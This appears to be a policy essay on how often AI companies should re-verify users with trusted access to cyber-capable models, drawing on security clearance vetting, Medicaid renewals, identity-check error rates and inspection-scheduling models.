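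The questionnaire also covers things that no database holds, such as close relationships with foreign citizens. People can lie about these, as Benjamin Bishop did when he disguised his lover's name, but an honest person whose life has changed will usually report the change. Knowingly lying on the form is also a crime, so the government has grounds to act even if it can't prove anything worse.

The government still conducts full national security reinvestigations, but now mostly to resolve serious problems that continuous vetting has raised. In effect, events rather than dates now trigger its most expensive check, though it still runs a cheap one on a schedule.

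It also kept two other triggers. Someone who moves to a job with greater risk goes through more vetting, much as a trusted AI user might when a stronger model comes out. Officials also told GAO that a person who has been away from government for more than five years needs a new initial vetting decision.

The five-year limit on absence, which applies once the government has stopped monitoring someone, is the closest thing to true expiry in the reformed system. Eanes says that people who stay enrolled no longer have to worry about their investigation being too old. This makes sense because the government has kept receiving information about them, whereas it has only an old file on someone who has been away for five years. The same reasoning would support ending the trusted status of an AI user who has not logged in for a long time, even at a company that never applied expiry to active users.

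### Alerts that nobody resolves

Continuous vetting has created its own queue. During the June quarter of 2026, pending cases in which an alert needed further investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000. DCSA's total inventory of investigations rose too, from a low of 98,000 in January. The Performance Accountability Council's main report gives the new total as 121,000, while its supplement gives more than 152,000. More requests to vet new staff also contributed to the increase.

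Someone has to read each alert, and ODNI officials told GAO that a security officer can spend about 20 hours a month sorting through alerts and following up on them. The State Department had enrolled about three-quarters of its eligible staff by 2021 and said it would need more resources to handle the rest.

At a meeting of government and industry officials on September 2, 2026, contractors complained about open alerts. LaToya Coleman, who runs security at the defense contractor MANTECH, said the alerts kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs, and she asked DCSA to publish expected processing times. In GAO's earlier survey, an estimated 35 percent of contractors had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations of alerts.

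The people affected often keep their current jobs. ClearanceJobs reported from the same meeting that some are still working in trusted positions when they try to join a new contract or a Special Access Program, which has extra restrictions, and the open case stops the move. Until the government decides the case, someone with a serious alert has too much access, and someone with a trivial one loses opportunities for no reason.

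DCSA has a reasonable excuse in some cases, because it also receives alerts about people who have changed employers or left trusted work and can be hard to reach. Contractors suggested that DCSA contact the company's security officer earlier, since that officer usually knows whether the employee still works there and how to find them. DCSA said it would consider this and was collecting better figures on how it manages alerts. For now, contractors have no clear deadline to hold it to.

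The system can be fast when no alert is open. DCSA takes up to two days on average to move a vetted person between organizations within the Defense Department. So continuous vetting helps most people a little but delays a smaller group. Nobody has published the size of that group or how long its members wait.

This suggests that AI companies could set deadlines for themselves. If an alert pauses a researcher's access to exploit development, the company could promise to restore it or explain why not within a certain number of days. Otherwise, a false positive that nobody reviews has the same effect on her as revocation.

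### What records cannot show

Even if every alert led to a quick and correct decision, continuous vetting would still miss a lot. It relies on records that courts, banks, border officers and other institutions make only after something has happened, and those records do not include what a person intends to do.

If OpenAI could run the government's seven checks on the researcher with trusted access to AI, for example, it might learn about an arrest, a bankruptcy or an unusual trip. It would not learn that her client had ended the contract in August, that she was lending her account to a friend, or that she had started to hate the companies she was supposed to protect. She might also have been arrested for something she didn't do and gone bankrupt because of medical bills.

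A hidden contact is just as hard to detect. Someone who meets a foreign intelligence officer while traveling may leave a record of the trip, but not of the meeting. If the two meet in a local park or talk only through an encrypted app, there may be no record at all. Payments are easier to notice, since a bank may report unexplained deposits, but most of the spies who began after 1990 received no payment.

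The checks can also come too late, since an arrest or a lawsuit can come long after a person has begun to change, or after the damage is done. Jack Teixeira started leaking around the beginning of 2022, a few months after the Defense Department announced that it had enrolled every service member with a clearance in continuous vetting. The checks then covered mainly crime and terrorism, and would not have picked up the notes his colleagues saw him taking.

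It is also unlikely that many alerts involve spying. Even if every clearance holder in Herbig's data who began to spy had set off an alert, there would be fewer than two such alerts a year among the tens of thousands the government now receives. The checks are worth having for other reasons, such as finding employees who are violent or in serious debt, but their success at that is little evidence of how well they find spies.

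Reinvestigations were no better than continuous vetting at uncovering spies, some of whom passed them while spying. But an interview let an investigator ask an unplanned question or notice that an answer made no sense. Under continuous vetting, someone with no arrests, no money trouble and no worrying answers on the questionnaire may go for decades without an interview. The rules allow some fieldwork at set times or after particular events, so the loss may be smaller than it looks.

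The government tries to fill the gap by adding what each agency knows about its staff, including how they use its computers. This became a requirement at stage 1.5 and was one of the harder ones to meet. In early 2021 only five agencies had met all the requirements, partly because the others lacked programs for insider threats and for monitoring user activity. An AI company, by contrast, can monitor how people use its model but can't search police or bank records.

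## What re-verification costs legitimate users

Around August 19, 2026, some individual members of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue found a "Start verification" button on the program's page, as if they had never applied. One had held trusted status for more than a month and another for one day. In a forum thread titled *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several complained that nobody had warned them. OpenAI's staff replied that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again and would get an email with instructions.

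OpenAI acknowledged on its help page that the error was its own, but it judged the new applications by its current requirements and did not promise to restore anyone. Support staff could not override or explain a result, and the program allowed no retries or appeals. By late November, OpenAI was letting some rejected applicants try again, though support still could not override a decision.

Some members reported that the second check failed. One followed the emailed instructions, was rejected three times, and then could not start the process again. Another exchanged more than 20 messages with automated support before learning that it could not change or explain the status. A member who had been using the Daybreak model in Codex could no longer open old conversations there. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), the member with more than a month of access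 says that support blamed the loss on a technical issue at OpenAI but called the new rejection "definitive".

OpenAI has not published the number of people affected. About fifteen posts in the main thread describe the problem. Some may be by the same person, and several also appear in the other thread. Anyone who verified again without trouble had little reason to post, so we can't estimate from the threads what share of members failed.

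Some of the rejections may also have been correct. OpenAI didn't explain the fault. If the fault let people through without passing a proper check, some of those who had worked normally for weeks may never have met the requirements. But if it only damaged valid records, the same people should have passed again.

OpenAI had handled an earlier mistake differently. It wrongly suspended some accounts on June 5 and restored them in under three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notices. In August, restoring everyone could have meant relying on approvals from a process OpenAI knew was faulty. That is a fair reason to check people again, but not to refuse to hear appeals from people who had lost access through OpenAI's own error.

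### Time, lost work and passports

The check itself is probably the smallest burden. If photographing a passport and describing one's work takes half an hour, repeating it every year would take ten thousand members a total of 5,000 hours annually.

Waiting for help after a failed verification can be a much greater burden. In *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, people describe going three weeks or a month without useful help, and one mentions others who had been stuck for up to four months. One had canceled a Pro subscription because it was useless for security research without cyber access, which probably made the problem worse, since Daybreak requires an eligible paid plan. Another said they were switching to Claude.

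Suppose the researcher who works alone lost her access in the week she needed to confirm her client's patch. She could test it by hand, which would take longer, or ask the client to wait. Attackers could exploit any remaining flaw in the meantime, so her loss of access would also put the client at risk.

A member who loses a security key and has no other way to sign in can start account recovery with a saved recovery key, but OpenAI then imposes a 48-hour wait that support can't shorten. Someone who has lost every sign-in method and every recovery key may never get the account back. OpenAI also rejects two security key models, the TrustKey T110 and T120, so a member who had bought one would need to buy a different one.

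A rejected member also needs a way to find out whether the software made a mistake. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, one user recorded the traffic between browser and server during a failed attempt. Persona's form had reported that it was complete, and OpenAI's system had then stored the result as "failed". The user accepted that completing the form did not mean passing, and asked only for someone to compare OpenAI's stored result with Persona's. According to the user, several support agents did not address this request and replied that they could not override results.

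Users who send identity documents also risk having them exposed. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a hack of an outside customer service provider might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Many had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age, so an appeal that asks for more documents can add to the risk.

A repeat check adds little risk if the verification company stores images for years, because a thief could already take the first photo of the same passport. If the company deletes images within a day, each renewal creates a new, short period of risk.

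Some members will give up, and a company shouldn't assume that most of them are dangerous. A consultant with other tools may decide that a third attempt isn't worth the effort, while an attacker who needs the access for a planned operation has a strong reason to keep trying.

### How often identity checks reject the right person

The best public figures come from a test by the US General Services Administration (GSA). *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 3,991 people. Each person used their own phone to photograph an ID card and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. The researchers reviewed the attempts by hand to exclude fraud, so nearly every rejection was a mistake.

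The researchers call such a mistake a false negative, but in trusted access it is called a false positive. They gave the products animal names to hide who makes them.

| Product | Genuine people rejected | Groups whose rate differed more than chance would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (lower) |
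| Dingo | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones (higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

A result of "None" doesn't prove that a product treats everyone equally. Only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin tones, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Three other products rejected that group at rates close to the upper limit of what chance would explain.

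Biometric Update's *GSA finds ‘bias’ in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment* describes earlier tests in which major commercial systems rejected Black users disproportionately often. At the time, GSA declined to use the technology until the problem was fixed.

The rates in the table may be too low for the general public. Fatima and colleagues left out people who quit before finishing all five products, and those people may have been less comfortable with the technology. But the rates are probably higher than the share of users a company would finally turn away. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so nobody who failed could try again in better light. Renewing members have also passed at least once before.

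At Marmot's rate, a yearly check of ten thousand honest members would wrongly reject 1,050 of them at the first attempt. If each year's results were independent, 43 percent of members would fail at least once in five years. In practice the same people probably fail repeatedly, perhaps because of a worn ID card or an old phone. Fewer people would then be affected, but each would have a much worse experience.

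It isn't clear from the study whether Persona made any of the five products, so these aren't OpenAI's or Anthropic's error rates, and neither company publishes its own. Still, the best of the five commercial products rejected a tenth of genuine people, so a program without appeals is likely to shut out some members who have done nothing wrong.

### When Medicaid restarted its renewals

Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, provides evidence on a far larger scale. States normally check once a year whether each person still qualifies. During the pandemic, the federal government gave states extra money on condition that they stopped removing people from the program. States resumed removals in April 2023.

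By September 2024 the states had completed 89 million reviews and removed 26.8 million people from Medicaid and a related program for children, according to GAO's *Medicaid and Children’s Health Insurance*. About 70 percent of the removals, or nearly 19 million, were procedural, meaning the state had not received the information it needed and never established whether the person still qualified. *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024) found nearly the same share, 69 percent, in slightly earlier data.

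Nobody knows how many of these people were still eligible, because states made no decision about eligibility in procedural cases (Soni and Blackburn, 2025, *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal*). The closest estimate is a forecast made before the reviews restarted. *Unwinding the Medicaid Continuous Enrollment Provision*, by ASPE, the federal health department's policy research office, projected that about 15 million people would leave, 6.8 million of them (45 percent) while still eligible. The forecast used historical patterns, and far more people lost coverage than it predicted.

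We could estimate how many eligible people lose Medicaid by counting those who come back, assuming they were eligible all along. Federal officials found that about 14 percent of those who lost full coverage between April and December 2023 had returned by March 2024, though people who lost it in December had only three months to do so. Dague and Myerson (2024), in *Loss of Medicaid Coverage During the Renewal Process*, followed people in Wisconsin for longer, using records from before the pandemic. Of those who lost coverage at the yearly deadline, 37 percent were back within six months and another 10 percent within a year.

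Many eligible people who lose access don't come back. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a 2026 study in which Eric Roberts and colleagues looked at people who have both Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people. Most live on fixed incomes that are unlikely to rise enough to disqualify them. Nearly one in seven still lost all Medicaid coverage for at least a month, and fewer than a third of those returned within six months. An AI company therefore shouldn't assume that a user who never reapplies no longer needed access.

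The people who fail to renew may be those who find paperwork hardest. In a national survey, Soni and Blackburn identified 2,190 adults who had tried to stay in Medicaid but could not complete the process. After adjusting for factors such as income and education, they found these adults were 3.3 percentage points more likely than current members to report high anxiety and 1.4 points more likely to have serious trouble remembering things. Losing insurance could itself have caused some of the anxiety. Security professionals are better placed to deal with forms, but some are ill, overworked or going through a divorce when the deadline arrives.

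In Wisconsin, people who had used Medicaid less were much more likely to lose coverage at the deadline. Coverage ended for 42 percent of those for whom Medicaid had paid nothing in their first six months, compared with 6 percent of the quarter of users with the highest costs. More than four in five of the high-cost users who lost coverage were back within six months.

If an AI company required users to renew their trusted status, many dormant accounts would probably lose it, at little cost to their owners, while most active users would renew. But ending trusted status after a long absence would remove it from the same accounts without making everyone else fill in a form, and the few heavy users who miss a renewal deadline would keep their status.

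### Passwords that expire

Forced password changes are a form of expiry that most office workers have experienced. The argument for them was that changing a password would lock out anyone who had stolen the old one.

Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested this at the University of North Carolina in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). The university had made people change their passwords every three months, and the researchers obtained the successive passwords of former students and staff in scrambled form. They recovered as many as they could, then wrote a program that tried to guess each person's next password by making common changes to an earlier one, such as raising a number by one or replacing a letter with a symbol.

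For 17 percent of accounts, the program guessed the new password in fewer than five tries on average, few enough to attempt on an ordinary login page. An attacker who had also stolen the scrambled password file could have found 41 percent of the new passwords within about three seconds each. The sample of about 7,700 accounts leaned toward people with weak passwords, because the researchers could include only accounts where they had recovered an earlier password. Even so, changing the password often failed to shut out someone who knew the old one.

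NIST, the US standards agency, has advised against scheduled password changes since 2017, and its 2025 guidelines forbid organizations that follow them from requiring such changes. NIST reasons that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and that they then alter the old one in predictable ways. An organization must still force a change when there is evidence that somebody has stolen the password.

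This doesn't count against Anthropic's seven-day keys, because software generates each new key at random and the old key is no help in guessing it. The lesson applies better to renewal forms. If a company asks the researcher to describe her work every six months, she will probably paste in her last answer and change the date. An honest user with nothing new to report would do that, but so would someone who didn't want to explain a change in circumstances.

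### Reviewers who approve everything

Re-verification can also tire the people who do the checking. In a periodic access review, like those in OpenAI's biology terms, a manager typically receives a list of employees' permissions and must keep or remove each permission. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Pooya Jaferian, Hootan Rashtian and Konstantin Beznosov interviewed people involved in such reviews. The problems they found included the number of entries, the technical complexity of the permissions, and the frequency of the reviews.

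Security staff often complain that managers approve the whole list of permissions without reading it. Solid figures are scarce, and a high approval rate alone would be weak evidence of carelessness. If employees still need 198 of 200 permissions, a manager who checks each one carefully will approve 99 percent of them.

There is better evidence that people miss things they rarely see. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, reports an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered images for a target, much as screeners search airport luggage. When half the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30 percent. Reading a list of names is a different task, but trusted users who no longer deserve trust are probably much rarer than one in a hundred,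 so a reviewer could miss an even larger share of them.

A company could test its reviewers by adding a few fake entries to the list that they should remove, such as an employee who left last year, and counting how many they catch. It could also shorten the list, because a manager who reviews only the twelve people whose jobs have changed since the last review is more likely to think about each of them.

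Reviewer fatigue makes the burden on honest users harder to justify. If a reviewer approves every renewal without reading it, users still spend time on forms and risk missing a deadline, but the company learns nothing from the forms.

### What renewals achieve

Lists of approved people go out of date when nobody checks them. Enrollment in Medicaid and the related children's program rose from 71 million to 94 million in the three years when states mostly stopped removing people. Tolbert and Corallo acknowledge that continuous coverage kept people enrolled who no longer qualified. Much of the growth was still legitimate, since many people lost work during the pandemic and some states widened eligibility.

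In the survey that Soni and Blackburn used, about 53 percent of former members said they had left because they no longer qualified, and 21 percent had chosen to drop the coverage. Only 13.5 percent had tried to renew and failed, though the survey underestimates procedural losses because it can't identify everyone who missed a letter. So even a badly run renewal process removed many people it was supposed to remove.

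Many people also leave before any deadline. In Wisconsin, about 243,000 periods of enrollment ended during the first eleven months, compared with about 90,000 at the renewal deadline. Reasons for the earlier losses included a reported rise in income, a move to another state, or the person's own request. Some of these losses may also have been mistakes, but changes of circumstance may still account for more departures than a yearly review does.

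When a state renews Medicaid coverage, it can compare a person's income with a known limit, often using records it already holds. An AI company can ask whether the researcher still has clients and confirm it with one of them, but it has no record of her intentions. The benefit of renewal is therefore likely to come from finding people who have changed jobs, closed their business or stopped using the access.

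### Features that reduce losses

Advance notice doesn't prevent most of the trouble by itself. Wisconsin mailed people a warning early in their eleventh month of coverage, nearly two months before the deadline, and a fifth of those still enrolled lost coverage. Without a similar group that received no warning, we can't tell how many people the warning helped keep it. The Daybreak members who lost access in August learned the reason only afterward, so they could not prepare or finish urgent work first.

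The strongest evidence concerns how much time people have to fix a problem. In *Program Recertification Costs* (2021), Tatiana Homonoff and Jason Somerville studied food assistance in San Francisco. The county randomly assigned renewal interviews to different days of the month but set the same month-end deadline for everyone. People with late interviews were about a fifth less likely to renew successfully than those with early ones, because they had less time to reschedule a missed appointment or send in a missing document. Since the interview dates were random, other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

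Wisconsin gave people a grace period by accepting late renewals for up to 90 days after the deadline, and it could restore coverage from the date it lapsed. Dague and Myerson don't measure how many people this helped. A grace period would work less well for AI access, because an insurer can pay last month's medical bill but OpenAI can't give the researcher back a month of lost testing. A company would do better to leave her access on while it reviews a renewal she submitted on time, as the government usually did for clearance holders with overdue reinvestigations. If that seems too risky, the company could pause her access to exploit development and leave malware analysis available.

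Never removing anyone for missing paperwork would prevent more losses, but it would defeat much of the purpose of the deadline. Maine paused these removals from August 2023 to August 2024 and removed only 8 percent of the people it reviewed, the lowest share of any state, while Montana removed 53 percent. Maine's figure leaves out most people whose eligibility the state could not determine, and some of them had presumably stopped qualifying.

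Reusing information the organization already holds looks more promising. States must first try to renew a person's coverage from existing records, such as income data from food assistance, and contact the person only if those aren't enough. More than 60 percent of successful renewals happened this way. GAO found that in five of the six states with the lowest removal rates, automatic renewals made up more than 65 percent of all renewals. Thirty-eight states also got permission to rely on older evidence of little or no income when no newer income data was available.

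These comparisons don't prove that automatic renewal caused the lower losses, since the states also differed in their eligibility rules and computer systems. Texas had a low rate of automatic renewal and a high rate of removal, but Pennsylvania, which also renewed few people automatically, was not among the five states that removed more than half. Still, people who are renewed automatically seem unlikely to lose coverage over a missed form, because the state doesn't need to send them one.

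An AI company could copy much of this. It could check that an organization's registration is still active and a security certificate is still valid, and contact the member only if something didn't match. It could also record that it checked a passport in May, along with the passport's expiry date, instead of asking for it again in November.

Some legitimate users will lose trusted status anyway, so the company needs a way to restore it. *US Coverage Changes During Medicaid Unwinding in 2023* found that first-year removals equaled 26.6 percent of earlier enrollment in the median state, while enrollment fell by only 14.0 percent. The gap includes both new applicants and people who regained their coverage.

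In September 2023 the federal health department announced that automatic renewal systems in about 30 states were wrongly assessing whole households together, so a child who qualified could lose coverage because a parent's renewal was incomplete. The department told the states to restore coverage for nearly half a million people and to pause procedural removals for those affected until they had fixed the fault.

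OpenAI could have done something similar in August for members whose original approval it could confirm from its own records. For the rest, it could have had a person compare Persona's result with its stored result before treating a new rejection as final.

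## How often to check: a worked calculation

A company that checks its trusted users more often will sooner catch one who has started misusing its AI, but it also spends more and wrongly rejects more honest people. A simple model can weigh these effects against each other. All the inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has published how often trusted users start misusing AI or how much harm they do. The model can therefore show what the best interval between checks depends on, but not which interval OpenAI or Anthropic should choose.

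### The basic formula

Suppose each check costs c, which covers the company's expenses and the user's time. Honest users turn dishonest at hazard rate r. A user who has turned does harm worth h per year until the company catches them. The company checks everyone every T years. For now, assume that a check always catches a user who has turned and that the company has no other way to catch them.

Checks then cost c/T per user per year. As with clearance reviews, a problem that arises at a random time waits half the interval on average for the next check. The engineering text *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same result for a machine that has broken without anyone noticing. The expected harm is therefore rhT/2, and the total is:

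yearly cost per user = c/T + rhT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(2c/(rh))

With c = $50, r = 1 in 10,000 and h = $1 million, the best interval is one year. Each year, the company spends $50 per user on checks and accepts $50 per user in expected harm. If a turned user could do only $10,000 of harm a year, the best interval would be ten years. On these numbers, a company might check users every year if they can develop exploits, and every ten years if they can only analyze malware.

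Because of the square root, a hundredfold change in h or r changes the interval only tenfold, which helps because r is so uncertain. If trusted users turned roughly as rarely as known American spies, at one in a million a year, the best interval with $1 million of harm would be ten years. At one in a thousand, it would be just under four months.

Small mistakes in choosing the interval don't matter much. Checking twice or half as often as is best raises the total cost by 25 percent. An interval ten times too long or too short raises the total cost to about five times its minimum.

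Engineers worked out this kind of model decades ago for equipment that can fail silently. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the best-known version, by Barlow and colleagues. It finds the exact best date for every check but takes trial and error to solve. Kaio and Osaki prefer a shortcut that amounts to putting the current hazard rate into the square-root formula. In their worked example, the shortcut cost less than half a percent more than the exact solution. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also has a solution that minimizes the worst-case cost when the probability of failure is unknown.

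In the earlier example of users with different hazard rates, five clean years reduced the average rate from 0.29 to 0.27 percent. According to the shortcut, that would lengthen the best interval by only about 3 percent.

### Should riskier users face more checks?

Medical researchers disagree about whether people at higher risk need more frequent screening. Frame and Frame (1998), in *Determinants of Cancer Screening Frequency*, argue that the interval should depend only on how fast the disease progresses and how good the test is. In their view, a person's risk can determine whether screening is worthwhile, but not how often to do it. They point out that up to a quarter of American adults have high cholesterol, yet the usual advice is to test only every four or five years, because high cholesterol takes decades to cause serious disease.

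O'Mahony, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of disease risk on the optimal time interval between screens*, reach the opposite conclusion for breast cancer, that the interval should shorten as risk rises. The conclusions differ partly because Frame and Frame calculate the share of cases that a schedule misses, which is the same whether the disease is common or rare, while O'Mahony and colleagues also count what the screening costs. A test that finds twice as many cases for the same money is worth doing more often.

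An AI company also has to consider costs, so the second approach fits it better. If it could tell users with a 2 percent hazard rate from those with a 0.1 percent rate, it should check the riskier group about four and a half times as often. But research on spies and extremists hasn't produced a reliable way to tell such groups apart.

### Wrongful rejections

A check also has a cost when it rejects an honest user. Suppose it rejects 5 percent of honest users, and each loses $2,000 of work before getting access back. That adds an average of $100 to the cost of each check, so c rises from $50 to $150 and the best interval increases from one year to about 1.7 years.

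The best commercial product in the US government's test had a rejection rate of 10.5 percent. At that rate, and with the same loss, c would be $260 and the best interval would be about 2.3 years.

The size of the loss depends partly on the company. If a person reviewed rejections within a day or two and the average loss fell to $200, c would be only $60 even with 5 percent of honest users rejected, and the best interval would be 1.1 years. A company that wants to check people often should therefore improve its appeals first.

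### Checks that miss

Let d be the detection probability. A turned user waits half an interval for the first check, as before, and each miss adds another full interval. The average number of misses is 1/d − 1, so the mean time before the company catches the user is:

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If d is 80 percent, this comes to three-quarters of the interval instead of half. Kaio and Osaki use the same factor for inspections that can overlook a failure. The best interval becomes:

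T = √(c/(rh(1/d − 1/2)))

The table shows the results with r = 1 in 10,000 and h = $1 million.

| Assumptions | Best interval | Yearly cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect check costing $50 | 1.0 year | $100 |
| Perfect check costing $150, including wrongful rejections | 1.7 years | $173 |
| The $150 check with 80% detection | 1.4 years | $212 |
| The $150 check with 50% detection | 1.0 year | $300 |
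| The $150 check with 10% detection | 0.4 years | $755 |

The five-month interval in the last row looks absurd for a nearly useless check. It follows from two assumptions. The first is that only a check can stop a turned user, so even a poor check is better than none. The second is that each check has a 10 percent chance of success, whatever happened at the last one.

The second assumption is often wrong. Frame and Frame found that more frequent screening for cervical cancer prevented fewer cases than their formula predicted. One possible reason is that a repeat test tends to miss the same cases as the first.

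Identity checks probably have this problem in an extreme form. Suppose thieves control eight of every ten turned accounts, and in the other two the original owner has become malicious. A passport and selfie check might catch all eight thieves the first time and never catch either owner. Its detection probability would be 80 percent, but repeating it every week would not catch anyone else.

Kaio and Osaki show that if inspections can both miss failures and raise false alarms, the first interval should be longer than the later ones, because a machine is certain to work when new but may already be broken after passing an inspection. This goes against the common intuition that people who pass a check should wait longer for the next one. The case for a long first interval is weaker for trusted access, because a company can't be certain that a new user is honest.

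### When monitoring would find the user anyway

Now suppose the company also monitors use and has the same chance each month of finding a turned user, which takes six months on average. Without scheduled checks, the expected harm is then $50 per user per year.

Adding a perfect yearly check cuts the average time the company takes to find a turned user from 0.50 years to about 0.28. This prevents about $22 of harm per user per year but costs $50. For ten thousand users, the checks would prevent $216,000 of harm a year and cost $500,000, or $1.5 million if we count wrongful rejections.

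Changing the interval between checks doesn't help. At any time, at most about one user in 20,000 has turned and not yet been found by monitoring. Catching that user prevents another six months of harm on average, worth $500,000. A single check is therefore worth at most $25, however long it has been since the last one. A $50 check can pay for itself only if monitoring takes more than about eight and a half months on average to find a user who has turned, and a $150 check only if it takes more than about 15 months.

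*Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* covers the same problem for machines that eventually show symptoms of a failure. *Use of the Hazard Rate to Schedule Follow-Up Exams Efficiently* (Dwyer, Prewitt and colleagues, 1983) bases the exam schedule for cancer patients partly on how much earlier an exam would reveal a spreading tumor than symptoms would. If the exam would reveal it only a few days earlier, there is little reason to do it.

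The six-month figure is an average over all turned users, and monitoring probably works much better on some than on others. It may quickly catch a user who asks for ransomware, but it may never reveal that the researcher's client has ended her contract, because her requests would look the same as before. A check keeps most of its value for detecting a change like that.

### One in six hundred

Even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag honest people. Suppose that ten thousand users passed a check a year ago, that about one of them has since become dishonest, and that nothing else has caught that person. Suppose also that a new check catches 80 percent of dishonest users and flags 5 percent of honest ones. It will flag about 500 honest users and, on average, 0.8 dishonest ones, so about one flagged user in 600 will be dishonest.

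The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar example with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. It assumes a test more accurate than real polygraphs, set to catch 80 percent of the spies. For each spy it caught, the test would flag about 200 innocent people.

The same test can be useful on one group and nearly useless on another. The National Research Council considers a weaker test that catches half of the guilty. If half of those tested are guilty, as among suspects in a criminal case, about 81 percent of the people it flags will be guilty. If only one in a thousand is guilty, the figure falls to 0.4 percent. In the Council's calculations, the share of guilty people mattered more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for flagging someone.

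If failing re-verification ended access, those 500 honest people would lose it, and the company would probably stop one turned user. A second, independent check with the same error rates would cut the honest group to 25, and about one in 40 of those who failed both would have turned. In practice, more than 25 honest people would probably fail twice, since the same people tend to fail repeatedly. It would be better for a person to review the account before the company removes access.

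A company could also make the check more lenient, which would wrongly flag fewer honest users but miss more users who have turned. The National Research Council notes that a lenient polygraph test may still deter people, as long as they don't know how lenient it is. The National Academies' summary of the Council's report, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), acknowledges that polygraph programs may deter some offenders and lead others to confess because those people overestimate how well the test works.

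The model leaves out deterrence, which would strengthen the case for checks. But with monitoring in place, deterrence would have to be strong to justify the cost of checking. If a perfect yearly check deterred half of the users who would otherwise turn malicious, the total saving would rise from $22 to about $36 per user, still less than the $50 the check costs.

### A single act

The calculation so far assumes that harm builds up steadily, as it might if someone used a model to run one fraud after another. But a user might instead do one terrible thing soon after turning malicious.

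Suppose that the act causes $1 million of harm and happens two weeks after the user turns. A yearly check has about a 4 percent chance of falling within those two weeks. Even a perfect check would therefore prevent less than $4 of expected harm per user per year, and it would cost $50. Checking twice as often would prevent twice as much harm but also cost twice as much, so changing the interval doesn't make the check more cost-effective. The check would be worthwhile only if the act caused more than $13 million of harm, and in that case the company should check everyone every two weeks.

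If the act took six months to prepare, a $50 check would roughly break even. The records of spies and extremists include both short and long preparations, so neither assumption is clearly right. But catching a user during the preparation is harder than the model assumes, because the check has to detect a plan before the user has misused anything. A second look at each especially dangerous request would apply even on the day after a successful renewal.

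### If users know the date

Another weakness of an expiry date is that the user knows when it is. A user who has become untrustworthy can behave well for the last few weeks, get a client reference ready, and pass the check.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies this problem for a regulator that inspects firms. A firm that knows the date has a strong reason to make an effort just before the inspection and little reason just afterward, which leads to what the paper calls "window dressing". If the regulator mainly wants to keep firms trying, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment. If it mainly wants information about the firms, it should use fixed dates, because an inspection soon after the last one is unlikely to reveal anything new.

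Their formulas show how far random timing can reduce the number of inspections needed. A firm makes an effort only if the next inspection is likely to come soon enough to reward it. Fixed inspections must be close enough together to motivate the firm even just after an inspection, when its motivation is weakest. With random inspections, its motivation never drops. Suppose future rewards and the effects of effort together fade at a rate of 100 percent a year, and q, their measure of how much motivation the firm needs, is one half. Fixed inspections must then come about every eight months, while random ones need to come only once a year on average.

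Random checks take longer than fixed ones to catch users who don't adjust their behavior to the timing. If checks can come at any moment and average one a year, a user who has just become untrustworthy will wait an average of a year for the next one, compared with six months under a fixed yearly schedule. With the basic model's inputs, the best random schedule would cost $141 per user per year, compared with $100 for the best fixed schedule.

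When a regulator cares about both effort and information, Varas and colleagues recommend a mixture of scheduled and random inspections. The regulator leaves each firm alone for a set period after an inspection, inspects some firms when that period ends, and then inspects the rest at random times. An AI company could get much of the benefit by checking each user on a random day in every calendar year. If a user became untrustworthy, the next check would come seven months later on average, only one month later than with a fixed annual date. However, a user checked early in the year would still know that no other check was due until January.

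*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports field evidence that people exploit predictable inspections. In the trial, inspectors tried to stop vendors from selling hake, a fish, and their visits varied in frequency and predictability. Vendors were about 3.5 times as likely to hide the fish when visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other arrangement. Where visits were predictable, freezing the fish, another way around the rules, also rose from 7.2 to 10 percent during the month.

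If inspections are predictable, holding them more often can give people more chances to learn how to evade them. The formula for T leaves this out because it treats d as fixed.

Surprise matters more for some checks than others. Knowing the date of a selfie check does little to help a thief, who still doesn't have the owner's face, but it gives anyone time to prepare a description of recent work. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) also finds that inspections at fixed times work best when the regulator wants firms to report their own violations as well as comply. An AI company that relies on customers to report changes may therefore have a reason to keep some check dates predictable, provided customers are willing to report.

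### How quickly should old conduct stop counting?

A company could also give past behavior less weight as it ages, so that trust fades gradually instead of ending on a set date. Online marketplaces face a similar choice with their sellers.

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) estimates the chance that a seller's next transaction will go well as (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2), where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of past transactions that went well and badly. Seven good transactions and one bad one give 80 percent. To allow for people who change, the system multiplies the old totals by a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 each time a new rating arrives. A factor of 1 gives all ratings equal weight, while a factor of 0 counts only the latest.

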